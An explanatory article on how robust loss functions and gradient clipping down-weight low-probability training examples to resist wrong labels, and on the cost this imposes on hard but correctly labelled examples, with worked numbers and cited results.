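# Down-weighting low-confidence training examples: protection against wrong labels and the cost to hard correct examples

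## Wrong labels, low predicted probability and the argument for ignoring such examples

In supervised learning, down-weighting low-confidence examples means reducing the influence of training examples whose labels the model currently assigns a low probability. This is meant to protect against wrong labels, which tend to receive low probabilities once the model has learned something from the right ones. Correct examples that are rare or difficult also tend to receive low probabilities, so the method reduces their influence too. Most of the theory comes from image classification, but the question now also arises for language models, since predicting the next word or word fragment is classification with tens of thousands of classes.

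Large datasets contain wrong labels because careful labelling is expensive. Developers instead hire crowd workers, collect images through web searches, or write rules that label text automatically. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that counts any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive, which mislabels a review saying that nothing in the film was pleasant. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported error rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real-world datasets. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found 5% to 40% disagreement between experts, or between one expert's repeated readings, depending on the specialty. Not every such disagreement means a label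 is wrong, but many labels in these datasets are clearly less certain than the training procedure assumes.

### How a label changes a model

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the classes cat, chicken and dog. The model first computes a real-number score for each class. It then applies the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

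The given label of a training example is the one attached to it in the dataset, right or wrong. The predicted probability, p, is what the model currently assigns to that label. For the photograph above, p is 0.69 if the given label is "chicken" and 0.10 if it is "dog". "Low confidence" here always means low p, which doesn't imply that the model is undecided. For example, if a model assigns 0.90 to "cat" and the given label is "dog", p is low even though the model's prediction is firm.

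The standard measure of how badly the model does on an example is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of p. It is 0.37 for the photograph labelled "chicken" and 2.30 for the same photograph labelled "dog", and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. At each step, the training procedure takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of each example's loss, which is how the loss would change if each of the model's internal parameters moved slightly. It then averages these gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. An example with a large gradient therefore moves the model further than an example with a small one, although both count once in the dataset.

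### Why the least probable examples push hardest

The size of each example's contribution comes from the derivatives of its loss. Substituting the softmax into minus log p gives the loss as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all scores, minus the score of the given label. Its derivative is p − 1 with respect to the given label's score, and with respect to any other class's score it is the probability of that class. A gradient step therefore raises the given label's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other score in proportion to that class's probability. For the photograph labelled "chicken", the upward push on the chicken score is 0.31. If the same photograph is labelled "dog", the upward push on the dog score is 0.90 and the downward push on the chicken score is 0.69.

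The same quantity, 1 − p, appears when the rival classes are lumped together. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) uses a margin equal to the log-odds of the given label, log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. Under cross-entropy, the loss changes with p at the rate −1/p, and p changes with the margin at the rate p(1 − p), so the loss changes with the margin at the rate −(1 − p). The gradient weight of an example, meaning how strongly it pushes up its own margin, is therefore 1 − p.

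Some accounts consider only the first factor. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) describes cross-entropy as weighting each example by 1/p, which has no upper limit. This weight measures the push on the probability itself. When the push is measured on the margin, the second factor cancels the growth of 1/p and keeps the weight below 1. Under both measures, examples with lower p are pushed harder.

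Three images, all labelled "dog", illustrate this. The first shows a typical dog. The second shows a dog of a rare breed with very few training examples, and the model gives "cat" a higher probability than "dog". The third shows a cat that somebody mislabelled. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Image | Given label "dog" is | p | Cross-entropy | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
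| Typical dog | right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| Rare breed | right | 0.05 | 3.00 | −2.94 | 0.95 |
| Cat | wrong | 0.05 | 3.00 | −2.94 | 0.95 |

The rare breed and the cat each push nineteen times as hard as the typical dog. Suppose a training set holds ninety typical dogs, five dogs of the rare breed and five mislabelled cats. The typical dogs contribute a total push of 4.5, the rare dogs 4.75 and the cats another 4.75. The rare dogs and the cats make up only ten of the hundred images but supply about two thirds of the total push, and half of that share comes from wrong labels.

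With clean data this emphasis is an advantage. The model has little left to learn from its ninety-first typical dog and much more to learn from the rare breed, and cross-entropy gives the rare breed more weight without anyone having to choose weights. Zhang and Sabuncu call this implicit weighting desirable for clean data, but add that it can cause overfitting when labels are wrong. The push from an example fades only as its p rises toward 1, so training keeps pushing the model until it outputs "dog" for the mislabelled cat. Large neural networks have enough capacity to fit any labelling, including the errors, and Song and colleagues say this capacity makes them vulnerable to wrong labels.

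Fitting the label affects other images differently in the two cases. The scores depend on the features of the input, so a training update on one image also changes the scores of similar images. Raising the dog score for the rare breed helps the model classify other photographs of that breed. Raising it for the cat either raises it for other cats too, which is harmful, or affects only that photograph. The second outcome is memorisation, in which the model fits a label it would not have predicted without that example in the training set. The value of p does not reflect these differences. If the rare dog and the cat have the same p, any rule that sets weights by p alone gives them the same weight.

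### Three patterns of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels noise, and the noise rate is the fraction of training examples with a wrong label. How well a model can learn despite the noise depends on this rate and, to a large extent, on which examples are mislabeled.

Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, affects every example with the same probability and produces every wrong class equally often. For example, an annotator working quickly through thousands of photographs sometimes hits a wrong key, regardless of what the photograph shows. With K classes and a noise rate η, each wrong class has a probability of η/(K − 1). *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) uses this definition. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) instead draws the replacement label from all classes, including the true one, so with ten classes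 a nominal noise rate of 40% makes only 36% of the labels wrong.

Class-dependent noise varies with the true class but not with the particular image. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or camera angle. A table with one entry for each pair of classes describes such noise completely. Researchers often create it for experiments from a list of classes that look alike. In the list from *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster*, which includes the third image above, cats become dogs, deer become horses and birds become airplanes.

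Instance-dependent noise varies with the individual input. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, a blurry X-ray leads to more wrong diagnoses than a sharp one. Hu and Ma, like Song and colleagues, consider this pattern more realistic than uniform noise. It is also harder to handle for any method that relies on p, because the images that confuse people may also confuse the model, and the errors are then mixed in with difficult correct examples. Uniform errors mostly fall on ordinary images, where they should stand out more.

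The definitions assume that the labels still carry information and that each input has exactly one right label. For the first assumption, in the two-class case, Zhu and colleagues require the two error rates to add up to less than one. If 60% of wolves were labelled "husky" and 60% of huskies were labelled "wolf", a model would learn the names the wrong way round. The second assumption fails for some inputs. If six competent annotators call a blurry photograph a shirt and four call it a T-shirt, the photograph is ambiguous rather than mislabelled, whichever label it ends up with.

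### The argument in four premises

According to Zhang and Sabuncu, an ideal algorithm would train on all the correctly labelled data and ignore the wrong labels. Nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong, so down-weighting relies on p, the probability the model assigns to the given label. It gives low-p examples a smaller gradient weight than the 1 − p they have under cross-entropy, and some methods reduce that weight to zero. Down-weighting is usually done with a robust loss, which is designed so that wrong labels have little effect on the trained model. Hu and Ma are among those still proposing new robust losses. The argument for down-weighting has four premises.

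1. Shrinking the gradient of low-p examples keeps the model from learning wrong labels without stopping it from learning the rest.
2. Wrong labels receive low p.
3. Low-p examples are mostly wrong.
4. What the model loses on the correct low-p examples is worth less than what it gains by ignoring the wrong ones.

Evidence for one premise does not automatically support another, and the sections below examine them in turn.

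At the start of training, a model has learned nothing, and with a hundred classes it gives most labels a predicted probability p of around 0.01. Even a typical image of a dog starts with a low p. A rule that down-weights low-p examples therefore has to let the model get past this stage, or the model won't learn from correct labels either.

The third premise is the converse of the second, and one can hold without the other. In the training set of a hundred images, every mislabelled cat has a low p, as the second premise says, but only half of the low-p images are mislabelled. If there were fifteen dogs of the rare breed instead of five, that share would drop to a quarter, even though the cats would be unchanged. The third premise therefore depends on how common errors are relative to hard correct examples, the correctly labelled ones that the model learns late or gives a low p. Older methods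 that delete suspicious examples had this problem. Song and colleagues describe them as prone to "over-cleaning", the removal of too many examples with true labels.

Even if most low-p examples are wrong, the correct ones may matter a great deal. Chibane and colleagues point out that difficult correct examples often come from sparse regions of the data, where discarding them leaves nothing from which to learn the boundary between classes. All five dogs of the rare breed could be lost from training in this way, and typical dogs would not replace them. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) observe in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that methods for noisy labels prefer examples with a small loss, because they are more likely to be correct, while methods for unbalanced classes do the opposite and prefer examples with a large loss, because they are more likely to belong to the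 minority class. Wei and colleagues find the same conflict in medical work, where one literature treats high-loss cases as noise and another treats them as valuable hard examples.

A dataset can be both noisy and unbalanced, and then the loss alone is not enough to decide which policy is right. Ren and colleagues mention driving, where most training images show standard vehicles but the system must also recognise an ambulance with very high accuracy. They conclude that the problem is "inherently ill-defined" until someone specifies an unbiased test set. The fourth premise also leaves the test unspecified. If rare breeds make up one photograph in a thousand, giving them up barely lowers average accuracy, but when the test is accuracy on each breed, it could do more harm than ignoring the mislabelled cats does good.

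## How a loss function shrinks the gradient of improbable examples

Cross-entropy weights an example's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label, so the weight is close to its maximum when p is small. Other loss functions give different weights, and for a large family of them, one formula gives the weight in terms of p.

### The gradient weight of a loss that depends only on p

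Suppose the loss is a function f(p) of the predicted probability alone and falls as p rises. The calculation for cross-entropy carries over, with the slope f′(p) in place of −1/p. The other factor, p(1 − p), comes from the softmax and is the same whatever the loss. With the sign reversed, because training lowers the loss, the gradient weight is:

w(p) = −f′(p) · p(1 − p)

Ou and Zhang show that all losses of this kind push an example's scores in the same direction and differ only in the weight. Choosing a loss therefore means choosing the weight an example gets at each value of p. The formula does not cover losses that also depend on the probabilities of the other classes, such as normalised cross-entropy, which divides −log p by the sum of the negative log probabilities of all classes.

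Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. For the photograph labelled "chicken", with probabilities of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, the sum is 0.31 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.62. The sum is always 2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the given label. The 2 only changes the scale, so most authors write the loss as 1 − p. Its slope with respect to p is −1 everywhere, so the factor of p that cancels under cross-entropy remains, and the weight is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

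Zhang and Sabuncu introduced generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q with q between 0 and 1, as a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and is mean absolute error at q = 1. Its slope is −p^(q−1), which gives the weight p^q(1 − p). Setting the derivative of the weight to zero gives q(1 − p) = p, so the weight peaks at p = q/(1 + q). For q = 0.7, the value in most of their experiments, the peak is at p ≈ 0.41.

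| Loss | f(p) | Gradient weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | (1 − p^q)/q | p^q(1 − p) | 0.039 | 0.180 | 0.308 | 0.093 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The three losses have nearly the same gradient at p = 0.9, but their gradients differ by a factor of up to a hundred at p = 0.01. In the training set of a hundred images, the five mislabelled cats contribute 34% of the total gradient under cross-entropy, 11% under generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7, and 5% under mean absolute error, which equals their share of the images. The five rare dogs' share of the gradient falls just as much.

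Zhang and Sabuncu say that mean absolute error treats every example equally, since its slope with respect to p is constant. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, object that the gradient reaches the parameters through the scores, and that the gradient with respect to the scores is largest for examples with p near 0.5. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after making 40% of the labels wrong. With cross-entropy, the network reproduced 75.0% of the wrong labels and 96.2% of the right ones. With mean absolute error, it reproduced only 8.1% of the wrong labels, but also only 74.3% of the right ones. The first premise of the argument is that shrinking these gradients blocks wrong labels without blocking right ones, and this result supports only the first part.

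Under generalized cross-entropy, every example with p above zero still pushes the network towards its given label, and below the peak the push gets stronger as p rises. If a cat image mislabelled as a dog gains some probability for that label, perhaps because updates on similar images raised its dog score, it then counts for more. Zhang and Sabuncu found that larger values of q delayed the fitting of wrong labels, and that above some value of q, which was higher for noisier data, the network did not start fitting them before training converged. Hu and Ma report that under several kinds of noise the accuracy of generalized cross-entropy climbs quickly, then stalls or declines as the network fits the wrong labels.

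### Cut-offs and reversed gradients

The truncated version of generalized cross-entropy, also from Zhang and Sabuncu, removes the remaining gradient from improbable examples. Its loss is constant for every p up to a threshold k, so the gradient weight there is zero. Above k, the weight is the usual p^q(1 − p). They set k to 0.5, so the rare dog and the mislabelled cat, both at 0.05, would contribute nothing.

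Nearly every label has a low p at the start of training, so Zhang and Sabuncu first trained on all the examples, for 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and for 80 of 150 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They then recomputed every ten epochs which examples lay above the threshold. An excluded example could return if training on other images had raised its p. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 81.9% for cross-entropy, 87.1% for generalized cross-entropy and 87.6% for the truncated version. At 80% noise the figures were 53.8%, 64.1% and 67.9%, so truncation helped much more when most labels were wrong.

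Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, studied two harsher losses. One of them, the piecewise-zero loss, is ordinary cross-entropy when p, the probability the model gives the labelled class, is above a cut-off, and zero when p is below it. An example's weight is therefore 1 − p above the cut-off and zero below it. The best cut-offs were low, between 0.005 and 0.1 in the main experiments, so an example just above the cut-off gets nearly the full weight. The best cut-off rose with the noise rate.

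Their "blurry" loss is −p^γ log p, for which the formula gives the weight p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ log p). This weight is negative when p is below e^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.5, the sign changes at p = 0.135, and an example at p = 0.05 has a weight of −0.11. When the weight is negative, training lowers the probability of the given label further. This is a correction for the mislabelled cat, but it also teaches the model that the rare dog, whose label is correct, is not a dog. Pellegrino and colleagues observed something similar on CIFAR-100, where the gradients of most correctly labelled examples pointed away from their labels in the first epochs before the pattern reversed.

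Pellegrino and colleagues used the trained models to find wrong labels and did not measure how accurately the models classified new images. They mostly used confident learning, which trains on four fifths of the data, predicts the remaining fifth, and flags examples whose given label looks unlikely while another class looks likely. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that are flagged. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.769 for cross-entropy, 0.909 for generalized cross-entropy, and 0.912 for both new losses. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.712 for cross-entropy, 0.800 for both generalized cross-entropy and the blurry loss, and 0.801 for the piecewise-zero loss. The advantage over generalized cross-entropy is tiny, and Pellegrino and colleagues tuned the new losses for each dataset and noise rate but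 left generalized cross-entropy's q at 0.7.

The results also depended on the detection method. A second method takes the gap between the given label's score and the highest other score, and averages it over the whole of training. With this method, the piecewise-zero loss raised F1 on CIFAR-100 from 0.745 to 0.882 at 10% noise but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.886 at 40%. The loss also needed a warm-up. Performance jumped when one epoch of plain cross-entropy came first, but declined with longer warm-ups. Zhang and Sabuncu used forty epochs, but Pellegrino and colleagues started their CIFAR experiments from a network pretrained on another large image collection, so p presumably became informative much sooner.

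*Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a double-softmax cross-entropy, which passes the probabilities through a second softmax before taking the logarithm. In its tests with 60% uniform noise, mislabelled examples produced smaller gradients with respect to the scores than under the standard method throughout the first 20 epochs.

### Focal loss does the opposite

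Focal loss modifies cross-entropy but does not protect against wrong labels. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* to make a detector focus more on hard examples. The detector examines around 100,000 candidate locations in each picture, only a few of which contain an object. Each background location has a small loss, but together these losses can outweigh the rest. Focal loss therefore multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. With γ = 2, the setting that worked best, the loss of an example at p = 0.9 is a hundred times smaller than under cross-entropy, while at p = 0.5 or below it shrinks by a factor of four at most. Lin and colleagues call this the "opposite" of what a robust loss does.

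The gradient weight of focal loss is (1 − p)^γ · (1 − p − γp log p). For γ = 2, it is 1.06 at p = 0.01, 1.10 at p = 0.1, 0.30 at p = 0.5 and 0.003 at p = 0.9. In the set of a hundred images, the ninety typical dogs would contribute less than half a percent of the total gradient weight, and the rest would come equally from the rare dogs and the mislabelled cats.

The weight a loss gives to examples at low p is only one influence on how well it handles wrong labels. Focal loss pushes hard at low p, so one would expect it to do badly with them. But in the study by Pellegrino and colleagues it beat cross-entropy at finding errors on CIFAR-10 at every noise rate, and at 10% noise on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 it also beat both new losses. They attribute its success at low noise to flagging examples more cautiously, which produces fewer false alarms. Another possible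 reason is that focal loss almost stops pushing once p is high, so it may leave wrong labels at moderate probabilities where cross-entropy would keep pushing them towards 1.

### Two kinds of gradient clipping

Many training procedures already clip large gradients to keep training stable. In standard gradient clipping, if the length of the gradient with respect to all the parameters exceeds a threshold τ, the procedure scales the gradient down to length τ. This also seems to protect against wrong labels, since it limits how far a single step can move the model.

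Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that gradient clipping does not in general protect against wrong labels. They considered a linear model with two classes, trained on one example per step, where clipping is closely related to changing the loss. If all inputs have the same length, clipping changes the gradient weight from 1 − p to the smaller of 1 − p and a cap, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. With a cap of 0.5, examples at p = 0.4, 0.05 and 0.01 all get a weight of 0.5. The weight stops growing as p falls but never decreases, so no cap can give a mislabelled example with a low p a smaller weight than a correct example with a higher p. Menon and colleagues also show that for some datasets that a straight line separates perfectly, the best linear classifier under the capped loss does no better than guessing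 once uniform noise is added to the labels.

Menon and colleagues instead clip the slope of cross-entropy with respect to p, which is −1/p. They cap its size at τ and leave the factor p(1 − p) alone. For p above 1/τ, the weight stays at 1 − p. Below 1/τ, it becomes τp(1 − p), which goes to zero with p. With τ = 10, the change begins at p = 0.1, and the weight at p = 0.01 is 0.099 instead of 0.99. With τ = 2, it begins at p = 0.5, and the weight at p = 0.01 is 0.02. They call the resulting loss partially Huberised cross-entropy, after the statistician Peter Huber. It equals −log p for p above 1/τ and follows the straight line 1 + log τ − τp below that.

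| Training loss, CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | No added noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| Cross-entropy, parameter gradient clipped | 88.3 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 91.7 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| Cross-entropy, slope in p clipped (τ = 2) | 91.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 |

These results, which Menon and colleagues obtained with uniform noise, agree with the theory. On CIFAR-100, however, generalized cross-entropy did better than their own loss, scoring 52.0% against 44.4% at 40% noise.

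Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result about standard clipping relies on a worst-case dataset and a linear model, whereas neural networks are not linear. Training also usually clips the average gradient of a batch, which scales correctly and incorrectly labeled examples by the same factor and does not correspond to any simple change of the loss. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports that clipping did help in zeroth-order methods, which estimate the gradient from how the loss changes under small random changes to the parameters. Clipping these estimates improved test accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels were corrupted, because corrupted examples had larger estimates and were clipped more often. Clipping also down-weighted other hard-to-fit examples, including ones that people had found ambiguous. At 50% noise, clean and corrupted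 examples behaved alike and the benefit disappeared.

The distribution of p also changes as the model learns, so a fixed τ that suits the tenth epoch may be too loose or too strict in the hundredth. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, reset τ at every step. They fit two bell curves to the examples' cross-entropy values and treat the curve with the lower mean as the correct labels and the other as the wrong ones. They then estimate the ratio of the wrong labels' average clipped slope to that of the correct labels, and search for the τ that holds this ratio at a chosen value above 1. The ratio must stay above 1 because τ = 1 would turn the loss into mean absolute error, which clips the correct examples as severely as the wrong ones.

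On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, the moving threshold raised accuracy only slightly, from 84.6% with a fixed threshold to 85.2%. The gain was much larger with class-dependent noise, from 59.0% to 81.5%, and with instance-dependent noise, from 44.2% to 78.3%. Plain cross-entropy reached 76.2% and 60.4% in those two cases, so clipping at a fixed threshold was worse than no protection. On photographs from a web search, Ye and colleagues measured 68.5% for cross-entropy, 65.4% for the fixed threshold, 58.2% for generalized cross-entropy and 70.3% for the moving threshold. Protection that works against uniform errors can thus reduce accuracy when the errors are more realistic. The moving threshold still relies on p to separate correct labels from wrong ones, so a hard correct example with a high loss will tend to fall under the second bell curve and count as an error when the method sets τ.

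### The same idea in robust statistics

Statisticians worked on this problem long before neural networks, mainly for measurements with occasional large errors. Suppose someone measures a length ten times and gets 10 nine times and 100 once, because of a misplaced decimal point. The estimate that minimises the squared errors is the mean, 19. Each reading pulls on this estimate in proportion to how far away it is, so the wrong reading pulls hardest. Improbable labels similarly produce the largest gradients under cross-entropy.

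Huber's loss from 1964 is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so the pull of a reading grows only up to a limit. With the limit at one unit, the wrong reading in the example pulls no harder than a reading that is off by one, and the estimate is 10.11. This is the counterpart of capping the gradient weight, and it has a similar weakness. An estimator's breakdown point is, loosely, the largest fraction of outliers it can tolerate before its result becomes meaningless. *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) notes that the breakdown point is zero for regression estimators in which a reading's pull never declines as its error grows, if the inputs can also contain outliers. An extreme input can then move the fitted line no matter how large the rest of the sample is.

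With a redescending estimator, a reading's pull on the estimate declines once the reading is far enough away. Under the Cauchy loss, the pull approaches zero gradually, as the weight of generalized cross-entropy does for small p. Under Tukey's biweight, it reaches zero at a finite distance and stays there, like the weight of the truncated and piecewise-zero losses. If the biweight gives zero weight to readings more than five units from the estimate, the estimate can settle at exactly 10.

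*Maximum Lq-likelihood estimation* (Ferrari and Yang, 2010) is even closer to generalized cross-entropy. It replaces the logarithm in the usual likelihood with a power function, which multiplies each observation's contribution to the gradient by its probability density raised to the power 1 − q. Their q is one minus the q of generalized cross-entropy, and Zhang and Sabuncu cite their work as a precedent. Ferrari and Yang mainly wanted to reduce random variation in small samples, not to protect against wrong data. They accepted some bias in exchange, and they let q approach 1 as the sample grows so that the bias disappears.

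With a fixed q the bias remains, even if all the data are correct. Suppose waiting times at a bus stop follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. Ferrari and Yang's result implies that the estimated mean approaches q times the true mean. With q = 0.9 the estimate would be nine minutes, and with q = 0.3, which corresponds to 0.7 in generalized cross-entropy, it would be three. The estimate is too low because the method gives long waits less weight, as they are improbable. Classifiers have a similar bias on ambiguous examples. For the blurry photograph that six annotators in ten call a shirt and four call a T-shirt, the prediction that minimises the expected cross-entropy is 60% shirt and 40% T-shirt. For generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 it is 79% and 21%, and for mean absolute error it is 100% and 0%.

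Statisticians call part of this drawback a loss of efficiency, meaning that a robust method needs more clean data to match the precision of the best ordinary method. They usually choose the loss function's constants to keep the loss of efficiency small. For instance, *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018) uses a default aimed at 95% efficiency when estimating the spread of the data. *Conditional Maximum Lq-Likelihood Estimation for Regression Model with Autoregressive Error Terms* (2018) treats the choice of q as the same balance between efficiency and robustness. According to *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses* (2026), combining high efficiency on well-behaved data with strong protection is still difficult when the size of the outliers is unknown.

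The other drawback is that there may be several solutions. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) points out that a loss whose pull reaches zero can never be convex, that is, bowl-shaped with a single lowest level. In the example with ten readings, a search that starts near 10 stays near 10, but one that starts at 100 stays there because the nine correct readings are too far away to have any pull. If the search starts at the mean, 19, every reading is more than five units away, so the estimate doesn't move. A classifier with a high cut-off has the same problem at the beginning of training, when nearly every label is improbable.

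Statisticians have long chosen the starting point carefully to avoid bad local solutions. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) adds a global search method for the same purpose. The MM-estimator, which Victor Yohai introduced in 1987, begins with a highly robust estimate and then improves its efficiency. Warm-up for neural networks reverses this order when it begins with cross-entropy, the loss most sensitive to wrong labels, and then switches to a robust loss. This can work only if the model learns enough from the correct labels before it starts to fit the wrong ones.

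## What the robustness proofs guarantee and why training can still fail

Several proofs support the first premise's claim about wrong labels, but they describe the classifier with the lowest average loss and do not show whether training will find it.

### The theorem for symmetric losses

Most later work on robust losses starts from a theorem by Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all c possible labels add up to the same constant, whatever the model predicts. Absolute error is symmetric because its value for any label is one minus the predicted probability of that label, and the probabilities add up to one, so the c values always add up to c − 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With two classes, its two values add up to 1.39 when the model predicts 50% for each, and to 4.62 when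 it predicts 99% and 1%.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let L be the loss of one image for its true label. Under uniform noise with rate η, the image gets its true label with probability 1 − η and each of the c − 1 wrong labels with probability η/(c − 1). Because the loss is symmetric, the losses for the wrong labels add up to C − L. The expected loss with noise is therefore:

(1 − η)L + (C − L) · η/(c − 1) = ηC/(c − 1) + (1 − ηc/(c − 1)) · L

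The first term on the right is the same for every classifier. The second is the clean loss times a factor that is positive as long as η is below (c − 1)/c. Below that noise rate, the average noisy loss over all images increases linearly with the average clean loss, so a classifier that minimises one also minimises the other. For absolute error with ten classes and 40% noise, the average noisy loss is 0.4 plus 0.56 times the average clean loss.

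The limit on the noise rate η is high, at 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. At exactly 90% noise with ten classes, every label is equally common on every kind of image, so the labels contain no information.

The theorem holds for any data distribution and any family of classifiers, including simple ones such as linear models. Symmetry matters less for very flexible models. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that neural networks trained on labels with uniform noise below the same limit approach the lowest achievable error rate as the dataset grows, without any countermeasure. With ten classes and 40% noise, 60% of cat photographs have the label "cat" and about 4.4% have each of the other labels. The prediction that minimises cross-entropy matches these frequencies, so "cat" still gets the highest probability. With unlimited data and a sufficiently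 flexible model, plain cross-entropy would therefore also pick the right class.

Real training sets are finite, and each photograph usually appears with one fixed label. A large network can then memorise every given label, including the wrong ones, by pushing p towards 1 for each, and the average absolute error on the training set approaches zero, its lowest possible value. The theorem avoids this problem because it averages over the noise, as if each kind of photograph appeared repeatedly with freshly drawn labels. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, accordingly state the result for the limit of infinite data.

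### Other noise and other losses

When the noise is not uniform, the proofs by Ghosh and colleagues need stronger assumptions. Suppose the error rate varies from image to image, but errors still fall equally often on each wrong class. The classifier that minimises the clean loss then also minimises the noisy loss if its clean loss is zero. For absolute error, this means that it gives the right label a probability of 1 on every image. If its clean loss is a positive number ρ, the classifier that minimises the noisy loss can have a clean loss of up to ρ/(1 − cη/(c − 1)), where η is now the highest error rate on any image. With ten classes and ρ = 0.05, this limit is 0.09 if η is 40% and 0.45 if η is 80%.

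For class-dependent noise, the guarantee also requires zero loss on clean data, and within each class the right label must be more common than any single wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-loss condition restrictive, though in their experiments symmetric losses performed well under class-dependent noise without meeting it. Neither result covers annotators who label wolves as huskies mainly when the photograph is blurry, because the error rate then depends on the image and the wrong class is always the same.

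Generalized cross-entropy is not symmetric unless q = 1, so it gets a weaker guarantee. Zhang and Sabuncu show that its values for all c labels add up to something between (c − c^(1−q))/q and (c − 1)/q. In the calculation above, the sum no longer cancels exactly, and the width of this range limits what is left over. Under uniform noise, the clean loss of the noisy minimiser exceeds the lowest possible clean loss by at most:

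η(c^(1−q) − 1) / (q(c − 1 − ηc))

At q = 1 this bound is zero, as the theorem requires. With ten classes, q = 0.7 and 40% noise, it is 0.11, which is the loss of an image at p = 0.89. With 80% noise it is 1.14, which is also the loss of a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image, so the bound excludes almost nothing. Zhang and Sabuncu also derive a bound for class-dependent noise, but it limits only the difference in noisy loss, and it again assumes that the clean loss can reach zero.

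All these results concern the global minimum. The loss of a neural network has many local minima and flat regions, and none of the proofs shows that gradient descent gets past them.

### A region where 80% of labels say A

A robust loss can ignore correct labels even at its global minimum. Suppose the model cannot tell the photographs in some group apart, and 80% of them have label A while 20% have label B. It must then give every photograph in the group the same probability a for A and 1 − a for B. Under cross-entropy, each photograph labelled A raises a with weight 1 − a, and each photograph labelled B lowers it with weight a. These effects balance when 0.8(1 − a) = 0.2a, which gives a = 0.80.

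Under generalized cross-entropy, the weights are a^q(1 − a) and (1 − a)^q · a. Setting 0.8 times the first equal to 0.2 times the second gives:

(a/(1 − a))^(1−q) = 4

For q = 0.7, the odds of A are 4^(1/0.3), or about 102 to 1, so a is about 0.99. Under absolute error, both weights are a(1 − a), so the upward push is four times the downward push at every value of a, and a goes to 1.

If all the photographs show wolves and 20% of the labels are wrong, a prediction of 0.99 is closer to the truth than 0.80. If 20% of the photographs really show huskies, taken from too far away for the model to tell them from wolves yet, 0.80 is right and 0.99 is far too confident. The calculation uses only the label frequencies, which are the same in both cases, and a loss that depends only on p can't distinguish between them.

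The model predicts class A with either loss, but the choice of loss affects whether it will ever separate the group. A photograph labelled B has a p of 0.20 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under generalized cross-entropy, with gradient weights of 0.80 and 0.039. If some detail in the photographs would distinguish huskies from wolves, the push from each husky towards using that detail is about twenty times weaker under generalized cross-entropy, and it is zero at the minimum of absolute error.

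This is consistent with the theorem, which compares absolute error on noisy labels with absolute error on clean labels. If 20% of the photographs really show huskies and every label is right, minimizing absolute error already gives "wolf" a probability of 1. Adding uniform noise leaves that solution unchanged, which is what noise tolerance means, even though the solution ignores the huskies.

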